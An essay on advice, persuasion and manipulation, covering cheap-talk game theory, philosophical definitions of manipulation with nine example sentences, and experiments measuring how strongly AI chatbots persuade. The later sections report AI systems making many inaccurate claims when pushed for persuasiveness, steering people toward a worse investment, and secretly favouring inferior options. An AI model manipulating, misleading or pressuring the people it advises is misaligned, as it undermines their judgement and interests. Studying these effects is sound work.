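*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) gives the classic account of advice without a binding policy. An adviser knows something that the principal doesn't and sends a message that the principal can't check and that doesn't directly affect either side's payoff. The principal then chooses an action that affects them both. Sobel and Crawford show that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the adviser in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem.

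In the water board's case, x is the share of the full pipe programme that would suit the board best given the state of the pipes, which only the adviser knows. Before hearing from the adviser, the board thinks every value of x from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The adviser gives more weight to future customers, so it always wants a larger share, x + b, where b is the size of its push. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the share the board chooses and the share that side wanted.

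Suppose b is 0.1. If the board believed exact reports, an adviser that knew x was 0.5 would report 0.6. The board would learn to subtract 0.1, the adviser would report 0.7 to make up for it, and soon the board could no longer learn anything about x from exact figures.

The board can trust a rough message because the adviser can't exaggerate it slightly. Suppose the adviser can report only "small need" or "large need", with the line between them at some value t. The board responds with the midpoint of the range it is told, which runs from 0 to t for "small" and from t to 1 for "large". The adviser has no reason to cheat only if it is indifferent between the two messages when x is exactly t. What it wants there, t + b, must then lie halfway between the board's two responses, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b, or 0.3 when b is 0.1. The board then carries out either 15 or 65 per cent of the programme.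 An adviser that knows x is 0.2 wants 30 per cent, and it truthfully reports a small need because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is.

No finer set of messages is possible at this value of b. *Cheap Talk*, a lecture on the model (Dean, 2017), derives the condition that 1/p + 2b(1 − p) must be above zero for p different messages to be possible. The table applies this condition to several values of b. The error is the typical distance (the root mean square) between the board's action and the one that would suit it best.

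| Size of the push (b) | Most messages that can survive | Board's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |

Once b reaches 1/4, the adviser has only one message to send, so the board learns nothing, however much the adviser knows. The board may also learn nothing from an adviser with a smaller b because, as Dean notes, there is always another equilibrium in which the board ignores whatever it hears.

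The adviser loses too. If it could bind itself to report x exactly, the board would do x, and the result would always be 0.1 away from what the adviser wanted. With two rough messages, the result is typically 0.2 away, so the adviser's wish to push the board doubles its distance from the outcome it wants.

The board may be certain that the adviser means well and still discount its reports, because b measures only how far the two disagree about what to do. An adviser that keeps pressing a client towards a long-term interest gives the client evidence of a large b. It may win one vote on the pipes this way, but the board may then partly discount its next forecast of floods or droughts, even though the two don't disagree about those.

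People discount biased advice less than the theory implies. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh on biased experts, decision makers only partly discounted a recommendation, and most subjects were somewhat reluctant to lie. Openness about an expert's incentives could improve communication, but it did not guarantee unbiased advice. So an adviser that favours the pipe programme probably helps the board by saying so, but the board still can't trust it for as much detail as it could an adviser with no preference.

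Evidence that the board can check would restore more of it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a paper on advisers for whom lying is costly, distinguishes its subject from two older lines of theory, one in which advisers can say anything and another in which they can withhold information but not lie. In the second, a board that knows which way its adviser leans can treat any missing figure as one that would have weakened the case, so the adviser has little to gain by leaving figures out. The water board can check last year's burst records but not a forecast of bursts fifteen years from now, and the case for the programme rests mostly on the forecast.

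### Whether it is honest to withhold detail for someone's good

The warning to everyone above 1/2 contains no false statement. People know the rule, and their beliefs are right on average. Anyone asked at the start would choose this rule over exact figures, because the rule is worth 3/8 to her and exact figures are worth 1/3. Doctors and engineers routinely simplify for their clients without being called liars.

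But this adviser simplifies by drawing the line at 1/2 because people will then stop smoking. That makes the warning persuasion, though it gives a true and relevant reason. The woman whose risk is 0.6 stops because she thinks it might be 0.9, and the adviser knows it isn't.

The difficulty gets worse if she asks for her exact figure. She doesn't want to ask at the start, but she will tomorrow, when she has a cigarette in front of her, because a figure below 2/3 would let her smoke with a clear conscience. If the adviser answers such questions, a third of the people it warned will go back to smoking. If it refuses only those people, they can infer that their figures are below 2/3. Lipnowski and Mathevet make the same point about a doctor who reports only good news, since the patient can infer bad news from the doctor's silence. So the adviser has to refuse everyone it warned, including a woman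 whose figure is 0.95 and who may need it for some other decision, such as how much life insurance to buy.

An adviser could avoid hiding the figure by never working it out. Lipnowski and Mathevet observe that a doctor whose patients have a legal right to their test results must reveal those results but still chooses which tests to order. An AI adviser could likewise calculate only whether a risk exceeds 1/2. It could then truthfully reply that it has no exact figure, but a candid reply would also explain that it chose not to calculate one and why.

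That addition probably separates an honest policy from a dishonest one. A person who knows that the adviser is holding something back, and why, can object, go elsewhere or agree to the arrangement. If she believes instead that she has heard everything the adviser knows, the vague warning deceives her even though every word of it is true. An outside audit could help make the announced rule binding. But for someone of average bias, the adviser would give up its ability to answer a plain question for a gain of about 2 per cent, and in most cases it would do better to give her the number.

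## Where informing turns into persuasion and persuasion into manipulation

Besides choosing how precisely to state a risk, an adviser decides which facts to put first, how vividly to describe them, and when and how often to raise the subject. It could give the patient with high blood pressure the same advice in many ways, and some would leave her much freer to decide than others.

### Nine things an adviser could say

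The sentences below run roughly from those that leave most to her judgement to those that leave least.

1. A bare forecast: "Out of 100 people like you, 10 will have a stroke or a heart attack in the next ten years without the tablets, and 7 will with them."
2. A vivid forecast: "After a stroke you might wake up unable to move your right arm or say your daughter's name."
3. A recommendation: "I think you should start the tablets."
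4. An argument: "You're waiting for work to calm down, but it was busy all six times you put this off. If you wait for a quiet month, you'll probably never start."
5. An emotional appeal: "Think what it would do to your daughter if she had to give up her job to look after you."
6. A chosen frame: "These tablets cut your risk by 30 per cent."
7. A repeated, well-timed prompt: "It's Friday and your weekend is free. Will you take the first tablet tonight?" The adviser sends this every week until she does.
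8. The use of a known weakness: "Your doctor will be so disappointed if you put it off again." The adviser says this because it has learned that she can't bear to let people down.
9. A false statement: "If you wait another month, the tablets won't work any more."

All but the last can be true. The order is rough because the details matter. For example, a polite reminder on Fridays probably interferes with her judgement less than talk of her daughter giving up a job.

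Informing turns into persuasion when the adviser tries to bring about a particular choice, and the wording alone often won't reveal this. An adviser that gives her the bare forecast so that she can decide either way is informing her, but if it gives the same figures and leaves out the dizziness because it wants her to start, it is persuading her. The vivid forecast could also be either, because "stroke" may mean little to someone who has never seen one, in which case the description informs her. An outsider can get some idea of the adviser's purpose by checking whether it describes both sides as vividly. If it describes the paralysed arm but never what it is like to sit through a meeting while the room tilts, it is probably trying to get her to start.

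### Four kinds of doctor

Doctors have long argued about how far they may go beyond informing patients. *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) describes four ideals of the doctor's role, including two that lie between giving patients facts and steering them.

An informative doctor gives the patient all the relevant facts and carries out the treatment she picks. This doctor recommends nothing, assuming that the patient knows her own values and lacks only facts. An interpretive doctor assumes that her values may be unclear or in conflict, so also helps her work out what she wants, without judging it. A deliberative doctor acts like a friend or teacher, argues that some health-related values are worthier than others and tries to persuade her to adopt the worthier ones, but leaves the decision to her. A paternalistic doctor decides what is best and gives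 her information selected to encourage her to agree.

Emanuel and Emanuel imagine what four kinds of doctor would say to a 43-year-old woman with early breast cancer who has recently divorced and gone back to work. The evidence on chemotherapy for women like her was unclear at the time. The informative doctor describes the evidence and offers to enrol her in a trial. The interpretive doctor concludes from talking to her that she has too much else going on for months of treatment with a doubtful benefit, and suggests radiation without chemotherapy. The deliberative doctor recommends the trial, partly because it would help other women later, and mentions having no part in running it. The paternalistic doctor tells her that a few months of hardship are worth the possible extra years of life.

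An informative doctor would give the blood pressure patient only the forecast and the facts about side effects. An interpretive doctor might say, "You want to travel when you retire, and you also want to get through this busy spell without feeling ill. Would starting on a Friday suit both?" A deliberative doctor would recommend the tablets and argue for them. A paternalistic doctor might mention the 30 per cent but leave out how few people in 100 it represents.

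Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative doctor. They argue that people can reflect on their own wishes and change them, so a patient who merely picks from a list isn't fully exercising her autonomy. They point out that doctors already urge patients to stop smoking. But they would accept the informative role at a walk-in clinic, where doctor and patient meet only once and have no time to explore the patient's values. An AI adviser answering a stranger's single question is in much the same position, unlike one that has advised the same person for years. They also concede that a hurried interpretive doctor can present his own values as the patient's, and that a patient overwhelmed by illness may accept them.

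Emanuel and Emanuel think the deliberative ideal also suits much of what lawyers do for clients and teachers for students. So an adviser who argues for a choice and then leaves the decision to the other person is not a new idea. But the ideal doesn't settle which methods of persuasion are fair. A deliberative doctor can argue for a treatment, and could also mention how disappointed he would be if the patient refused it.

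### What makes an influence manipulative

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most of the competing definitions of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as influence that bypasses or undermines reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The 30 per cent figure fits this definition if the patient doesn't realise that the adviser picked it to make an impression on her. It would no longer fit if the adviser told her so. Weekly prompts don't fit, because they are obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such cases as a serious objection to the definition, since people ordinarily call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though the target usually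 notices them. A defender could reply that a patient who notices the nagging can weigh it or ignore it, so she still makes her own decision. That seems right about a reminder she can mute. It is less convincing about the disappointed doctor, because she may see exactly what the adviser is doing and still be unable to ignore it.

Other accounts start from the damage to her reasoning. If manipulation had to bypass reason completely, as people imagine hypnosis doing, none of the nine sentences would count. If it included every influence that isn't a rational argument, dressing up for a job interview would count. In 1996, Noggle proposed a definition between these two, in which a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation.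 The false statement fails the standard for beliefs, and the remark about the doctor fails the one for attention, because the doctor's feelings have little to do with whether she should take the tablets.

Philosophers who hold views of this kind disagree about whose standard counts. Suppose the adviser wrongly believes that her risk is 30 in 100 and frightens her accordingly. Her fear is out of proportion to the real danger, so the adviser has manipulated her by an objective standard but only made a mistake by its own.

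Accounts that define manipulation as pressure deal best with nagging and emotional blackmail. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who lets a patient know he will be upset if the patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced but agrees, to stay on good terms with the doctor. The doctor hasn't deceived the patient, and the patient could still refuse, though it would be awkward.

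Noggle has since tried to explain trickery and pressure in the same way. In his Mistake Account, from 2025, he argues that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which can be a faulty belief or emotion, or an akratic choice, meaning one that goes against the person's own better judgement. The patient who keeps putting off her tablets already thinks she ought to take them. If weekly prompts get her to start, she is doing what she thinks best, so by this reasoning the adviser hasn't manipulated her. The adviser would be manipulating a patient who had decided against the tablets and gave in to the same prompts to get some peace. Noggle says it remains to be seen whether people will accept that manipulative pressure works through akratic choice.

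The table applies the three kinds of account to the nine sentences.

| What the adviser uses | Is it hidden? | Does it make her reasoning worse? | Does it put pressure on her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare forecast | No | No | No |
| Vivid forecast | Rarely | If she becomes more afraid than the risk warrants | No |
| Recommendation | No | No | Rarely |
| Argument | No | Not if it is sound | Not unless it goes on and on |
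| Emotional appeal | Rarely | If the emotion doesn't fit the facts | If guilt makes it hard to refuse |
| Chosen frame | Usually | If she misjudges the benefit | No |
| Repeated prompts | No | If she gives in against her own judgement | Yes |
| Known weakness | Often | Yes | Yes |
| False statement | Yes | Yes | If it makes her feel she must hurry |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who keeps offering rational arguments after the listener has made clear that the arguments are unwelcome. This person has gone too far but doesn't seem to be manipulating anyone. So an adviser that never manipulates can still treat a principal badly by refusing to drop the subject.

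### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, agrees that manipulation can happen in the open, and argues that it is always careless. A manipulator uses whatever method works, without caring whether it shows the other person reasons to do what the manipulator wants.

Reading the nine sentences is not enough to apply this account, because it depends on how the adviser chose them. The vivid forecast is innocent if the adviser noticed that the patient thinks a stroke is something like fainting, and described one to correct her. Even the bare forecast could be manipulative if the adviser used it only because it had worked on similar patients, and would have sent her an irrelevant picture if that had worked better.

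This matters for AI advisers that developers train on results, since such an adviser might learn the line about the disappointed doctor without anyone having planned it. Some philosophers say that a system without human intentions can't manipulate people, and others say that it can only in a loose sense. Klenk's approach avoids much of this dispute, because an adviser can disregard her reasons without intending to mislead her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the related idea that a system is manipulative if its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways. The developers know what they rewarded, even though an outsider may not be able to tell what goes on inside the adviser.

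### A definition written for AI systems

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) avoids the question of intention by basing its definitions on an AI system's outputs. It uses "persuasion" for both honest and manipulative influence. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An output is manipulative if it is likely to convince people by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. It must also be likely to weaken people's control over their decisions or make those decisions worse.

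Because these definitions depend on likely effects, the bare forecast counts as rational persuasion whenever it is likely to convince her, even if the adviser doesn't mind what she chooses. The argument also counts, and the recommendation probably does if it comes with reasons. The false statement and the appeal to her fear of letting people down are manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues allow feelings a place in rational persuasion, since good decisions take relevant emotions into account. The sentence about her daughter could therefore count as rational persuasion if the daughter really would have to give up her job and the patient would want to consider that.

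They admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because many conversations contain both kinds of influence. Their example is a fitness coach who gives a client good scientific reasons to exercise and also shames the client about their body. A single sentence can also combine the two. "These tablets cut your risk by 30 per cent" is a relevant fact, which suggests rational persuasion, but the adviser may have chosen it because people tend to be more impressed by a relative figure than by a difference of 3 in 100.

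### Vividness and framing

The accounts lead to similar conclusions about the bare forecast and the lie. They differ most on the vivid forecast and the chosen frame, which are also the methods a well-meaning adviser is most likely to use.

Not everyone finds graphic warnings about smoking manipulative, even when the warnings tell smokers nothing new. This fits the hidden-influence account, because anyone who sees a diseased lung on a cigarette packet can guess why it is there. Under Noggle's standards the answer is less settled, because the effect depends on the person. If the patient has barely thought about strokes, a vivid description may lead her to give the danger the attention it deserves, but if she already lies awake worrying, it will make that fear less reasonable.

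Suppose a patient's present bias leads her to give everything in the future half its proper weight, and an adviser's truthful description of a stroke makes it feel twice as bad. The two effects cancel, and she decides as she would have decided in advance. An exaggerated forecast can do the same, but only by giving her a false belief, which a truthful description needn't do. The description could be seen as restoring the proper weight of a distant harm or as adding a second distortion to offset the first. The difference matters because the adviser can't tell how strongly the description affects her. If it makes a stroke feel four times as bad, she will accept side effects that she would have refused on calm reflection.

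Framing is a problem because several true statements can suggest different decisions. The tablets cut her risk of a stroke or heart attack by 30 per cent. They spare 3 people in 100. They raise the share of people who escape a stroke or heart attack from 90 to 93 per cent, and about 33 people must take them for ten years for one to benefit. A patient who knows that her risk is 10 in 100 can work out the rest, so the 30 per cent figure need not mislead her. A patient who doesn't know may think that the tablets save 30 people in 100. By Noggle's standards, the adviser has then given her a faulty belief without saying anything false. On the hidden-influence account, the adviser may have manipulated both patients, since neither knows why it chose that figure.

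A similar dispute surrounds nudges, subtle changes in how someone presents a choice that are meant to steer people without forcing them. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 per cent survive it than when told that 10 per cent die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Some philosophers doubt that a precise definition of manipulation is possible or necessary. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is more useful to ask which feature of an influence prompted the complaint, and whether that feature is a problem. With the 30 per cent figure, the complaint is that the patient may misjudge the benefit, and the adviser can fix that by adding "from 10 in 100 to 7".

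### Manipulation for the person's own good

Manipulation by an adviser doesn't seem harmless even when it leaves the patient better off. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend supports a decision she made freely and perhaps does the right thing on balance, but it would have been better to find a way that wasn't manipulative. Massimo Renzo argues that the problem is a lack of respect, because even when I manipulate you into reaching your own goal, I'm not treating you as someone who is free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

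On this view, a good purpose can outweigh the wrong of manipulation only when there is no decent alternative. The friend may have only minutes to act, but the patient's adviser has months and still has honest methods to try. It could, for example, help her choose a start date or ask her doctor whether a lower first dose would make her less dizzy.

### Why no presentation is neutral

A developer might object that these standards are impossible to meet. A doctor has to report a result either as survival or as deaths, and if she gives both, one has to come first. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. Even the choice of facts has an effect, since nutrition labels may lead shoppers to think about health rather than taste. If every presentation pushes people in some direction, the adviser might as well push them towards their long-term interest.

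The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that although people can't escape accidental influences on their choices, this doesn't entitle anyone to influence them on purpose by whatever method they like. In its example, Jones is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He notices a rival for the job near the door and deliberately bumps him onto the platform just as the door closes. Jones can't excuse this by pointing out that he was bound to bump into someone.

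The comparison is unfair to the adviser in that Jones harms his rival, while the adviser means to help. But the story still shows that "some influence was unavoidable" is a bad excuse. If the adviser's wording is acceptable, it must be for another reason, such as that it helps the patient understand her risk.

The adviser can also reduce the influence that it can't remove. It could tell her that without the tablets 10 people in 100 will have a stroke or a heart attack and 90 won't, and that with them 7 will and 93 won't. One number still has to come first, so the adviser could follow a fixed rule, such as always starting with the outcome without treatment, whether or not it would recommend the treatment. The order might still affect her, but the adviser wouldn't have chosen it to get her to start the tablets.

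The water board's adviser has the same choices. It could describe the forecast rise in burst mains, from 60 a year to 110, as "almost double" or as "about one more a week". A member who distrusts either phrase can ask for the numbers. An omission is harder to deal with. If the adviser leaves out what a 9 per cent rise in bills would do to the poorest households, a member who hasn't thought of them won't know to ask about it.

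## How strongly AI systems persuade, and at what cost in accuracy

Experiments with tens of thousands of participants suggest that talking to a chatbot for about ten minutes can change people's opinions on a political question, what they sign, or how much they give to charity. The line between fair and unfair persuasion matters because AI systems can have this influence. The methods that make an AI system more persuasive often make it less accurate, and most of the change in opinion fades within months.

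### Conversations full of facts

The largest study comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and several universities. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statements again. On average across conditions, they ended up about 9 points closer to the AI's position than a control group that had no such conversation.

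Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by the same AI model instead of talking to it. Conversation moved opinions about 3 points further than the message, making it 41 per cent more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52 per cent more with GPT-4.5. An adviser that can respond to objections therefore has an advantage over a leaflet, at least for changing opinions. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

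The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points. Tailoring the arguments to a person's views and background added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence did more, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values, or to use deep canvassing, a technique that relies on listening and exchanging personal stories, worked less well than the simple instruction. Across the different instructions, each extra fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

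Another method resembles the trial and error that Christiano worried about. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made freely available models 2.3 points more persuasive, and it made a small one about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

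### Which methods lowered accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and their colleagues used an AI model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations. The model rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and accuracy.

| Change to the AI system | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
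|---|---|---|
| Telling it to supply facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o |
| Sending the reply with the highest predicted effect (freely available models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training it to imitate persuasive conversations (freely available models) | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
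| Telling a large Llama model to make up facts | −0.7, possibly chance | −2.5 |

In the first row, the gain in persuasion is an average over all the models, but the loss of accuracy comes from a single model that the instruction affected badly. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy by 14 points in one experiment and 10 in another.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing, and after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more false ones were no more persuasive. The false claims probably appeared because a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of facts it can state reliably. If so, an honest adviser could check its claims before using them without becoming much less persuasive, provided enough true, relevant facts were left. There may not be enough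 for a question like the water board's, where the case rests on a few forecasts.

A developer who cared only about persuasion would have no reason to check the AI's claims for accuracy. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they disagreed at first. With that combination, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. The person therefore hears six or seven false claims per conversation instead of about one. They also hear about three times as many true claims, but have to tell them from the false ones.

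### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders. The 6,923 participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

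The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 6.9 for the canvassers and 4.7 for the ordinary online workers. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people in the first two experiments, and none of the estimates was higher than the AI average.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, the debaters made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

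The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When limited to human length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Which explanation is right affects whether this kind of persuasion is fair. An adviser that keeps going until it finds an argument that matters to the patient is giving her a reason. If she gives in because the list is long, the adviser is exploiting a mental shortcut, which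 El-Sayed and colleagues count as manipulation even when every item on the list is true.

Participants were also bad at noticing errors. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false. They felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A principal can't be expected to catch an adviser's mistakes during the conversation, so somebody has to check the claims beforehand.

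An AI adviser could write shorter replies. Even at human speed, the AI moved opinions nearly 10 points, about as far as the coached debaters did. A board member who hears 12 claims in 15 minutes has some chance of questioning them, but much less chance if there are 37.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An effect that fades this much could still be large enough to win a vote on replacing water mains, but some members might no longer agree with their decision by the time the higher bills arrived.

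### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people in the UK, that tested whether AI models could change people's opinions and whether they could get people to act on them. The models tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

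The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few versions to compare, there could still be a moderate correlation, but a strong one is unlikely.

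Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of the eight ways to get signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for getting people to plan how they would act and 23.7 for a combined strategy that let the AI choose among all the techniques, including emotional appeals and talk of future regret. If these estimates are right, an adviser that only helped people make a plan would have raised signing by only about 2.5 points less than the combined strategy.

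Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. The patient with high blood pressure is like the second group, because she already thinks she should take the tablets. More facts about strokes would probably help her less than deciding which evening to start and where to keep the packet. But signing a petition takes a minute or two, and Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether the results extend to behaviour with higher stakes, such as vaccination or dieting.

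The last of the experiments with human experts measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than people who had chatted about something neutral, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 and detected no effect from either kind of conversation.

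One conversation thus affected one gift. A single effect like this may be enough for a decision people make once, such as joining a pension scheme, but probably not for one they must repeat, such as taking a daily tablet.

### Following advice and benefiting from it

In political experiments, researchers give the AI a side to argue, but in ordinary use people ask for advice and the AI chooses what to recommend. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), another study from the AI Security Institute, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice.

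In the control group, whose members had chatted about hobbies, 59.5 per cent also said they had followed advice from the conversation, since the chatbot had made suggestions there too. Discussing a personal problem therefore added about 16 percentage points to the share who said they had followed advice. Nobody observed what the participants did. Some may have remembered wrongly or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and others may have followed advice to do something they were going to do anyway.

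The advice improved well-being no more than a chat about hobbies did. People who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being immediately after the conversation, and the groups did not differ by the follow-up. Participants who said they had followed the advice reported larger improvements than those who hadn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is.

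The advice may still have been useful. Well-being after three weeks is a poor test of advice about the long term, because following it often means accepting a burden first. If the blood pressure patient followed good advice and started her tablets, she might well feel worse three weeks later. To find out whether she had benefited, researchers would have to follow many patients like her for years and count the strokes.

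Participants also did not seem more cautious when the stakes were higher. More than 60 per cent reported following advice that an AI grader judged high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. A high rate of compliance could therefore mean that people recognise good advice, or that they follow most advice.

### One chatbot promoting good and bad investments

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked participants to set up a savings plan and choose between two providers of the same imaginary index fund. One provider charged a lower commission on each purchase, and the other took a smaller share of the fund at the end. One of the two options was always better, which makes it easier to see the difference between following advice and benefiting from it.

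If a saver pays in x each period, the commission is β and the final charge is α, then the plan pays out (x − β) × (1 − α) multiplied by a number that depends only on the market. In an invented example, provider A charges a commission of 1 and takes 5 per cent at the end, while provider B charges 4 and takes 1 per cent. For someone who saves 100 per period, A gives 99 × 0.95 = 94.05 and B gives 96 × 0.99 = 95.04, so B is better whatever the market does. For someone who saves 50, A is better, giving 46.55 to B's 45.54. A saver who doesn't do this calculation could easily think the choice is a matter of taste.

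A random draw decided which provider the chatbot would promote. Compared with people who got no advice, the share of participants who chose correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted the better provider and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. A developer who recorded only how often people took the chatbot's advice would have counted both versions as successes.

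Telling participants that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no detectable difference. Human advisers who earned a commission also steered people toward both the better and the worse provider, but less strongly. The bank's chatbot increased correct choices by 9.9 points more than they did when promoting the better provider, and reduced them by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. Professional financial advisers came closer to the chatbot's effect but did not match it.

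The experiment shows that an AI adviser can help with comparisons that people often get wrong, and that the same ability makes a dishonest adviser dangerous. It provides less evidence about short-sightedness, because participants made only a single choice about a virtual fund. The results can't show whether an AI could get people to save more of their real income or stick to a plan for decades.

### Whether people notice and resist

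*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes research by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and the conversation changed their minds more. Tomaino explains that people regard an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it.

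If he is right, telling people they are talking to an AI does little to protect them and may make them less wary. An adviser could partly correct for this by asking for objections and changing its recommendation when it hears a good one. For example, the water board's adviser might tell members that the case for replacing 8 kilometres of pipe a year would be weaker if bills rose faster than poorer households could afford, and then ask whether they expect that.

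Noticing a persuasion technique may not protect people much from it either. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI and then rank them again. The researchers chose stocks that could defensibly be ranked in any order, and assigned the AI an order to argue for in advance. For half of the participants, the AI framed its arguments around their personal circumstances and values. In that half, 59.2 per cent reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0 per cent of the others, and they moved further towards the AI's order. They recognised the personalisation and said the AI had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as more correct or trustworthy.

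This result seems to conflict with the political experiments, in which personalisation hardly mattered. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the subject may partly explain the difference, since someone's circumstances and values may bear directly on which investment suits them. Personalised advice can therefore be better advice. But the AI in this experiment had no better ranking to offer, so people who moved towards its ranking gained nothing the researchers could identify.

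AI agents with hidden aims have produced larger effects, though on weaker measures. Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases and personal conflicts. Some discussed them with a neutral AI agent and others with one that secretly favoured an inferior option. In the financial decisions, the odds that a participant rated the inferior option above the best one were about five times as high with the biased agent. For example, if 20 per cent did so with the neutral agent, about 57 per cent would with the biased one. Giving the agent a set of established psychological tactics did not clearly make it more effective overall. The measure is weak because participants only rated imaginary options and did not spend their own money.

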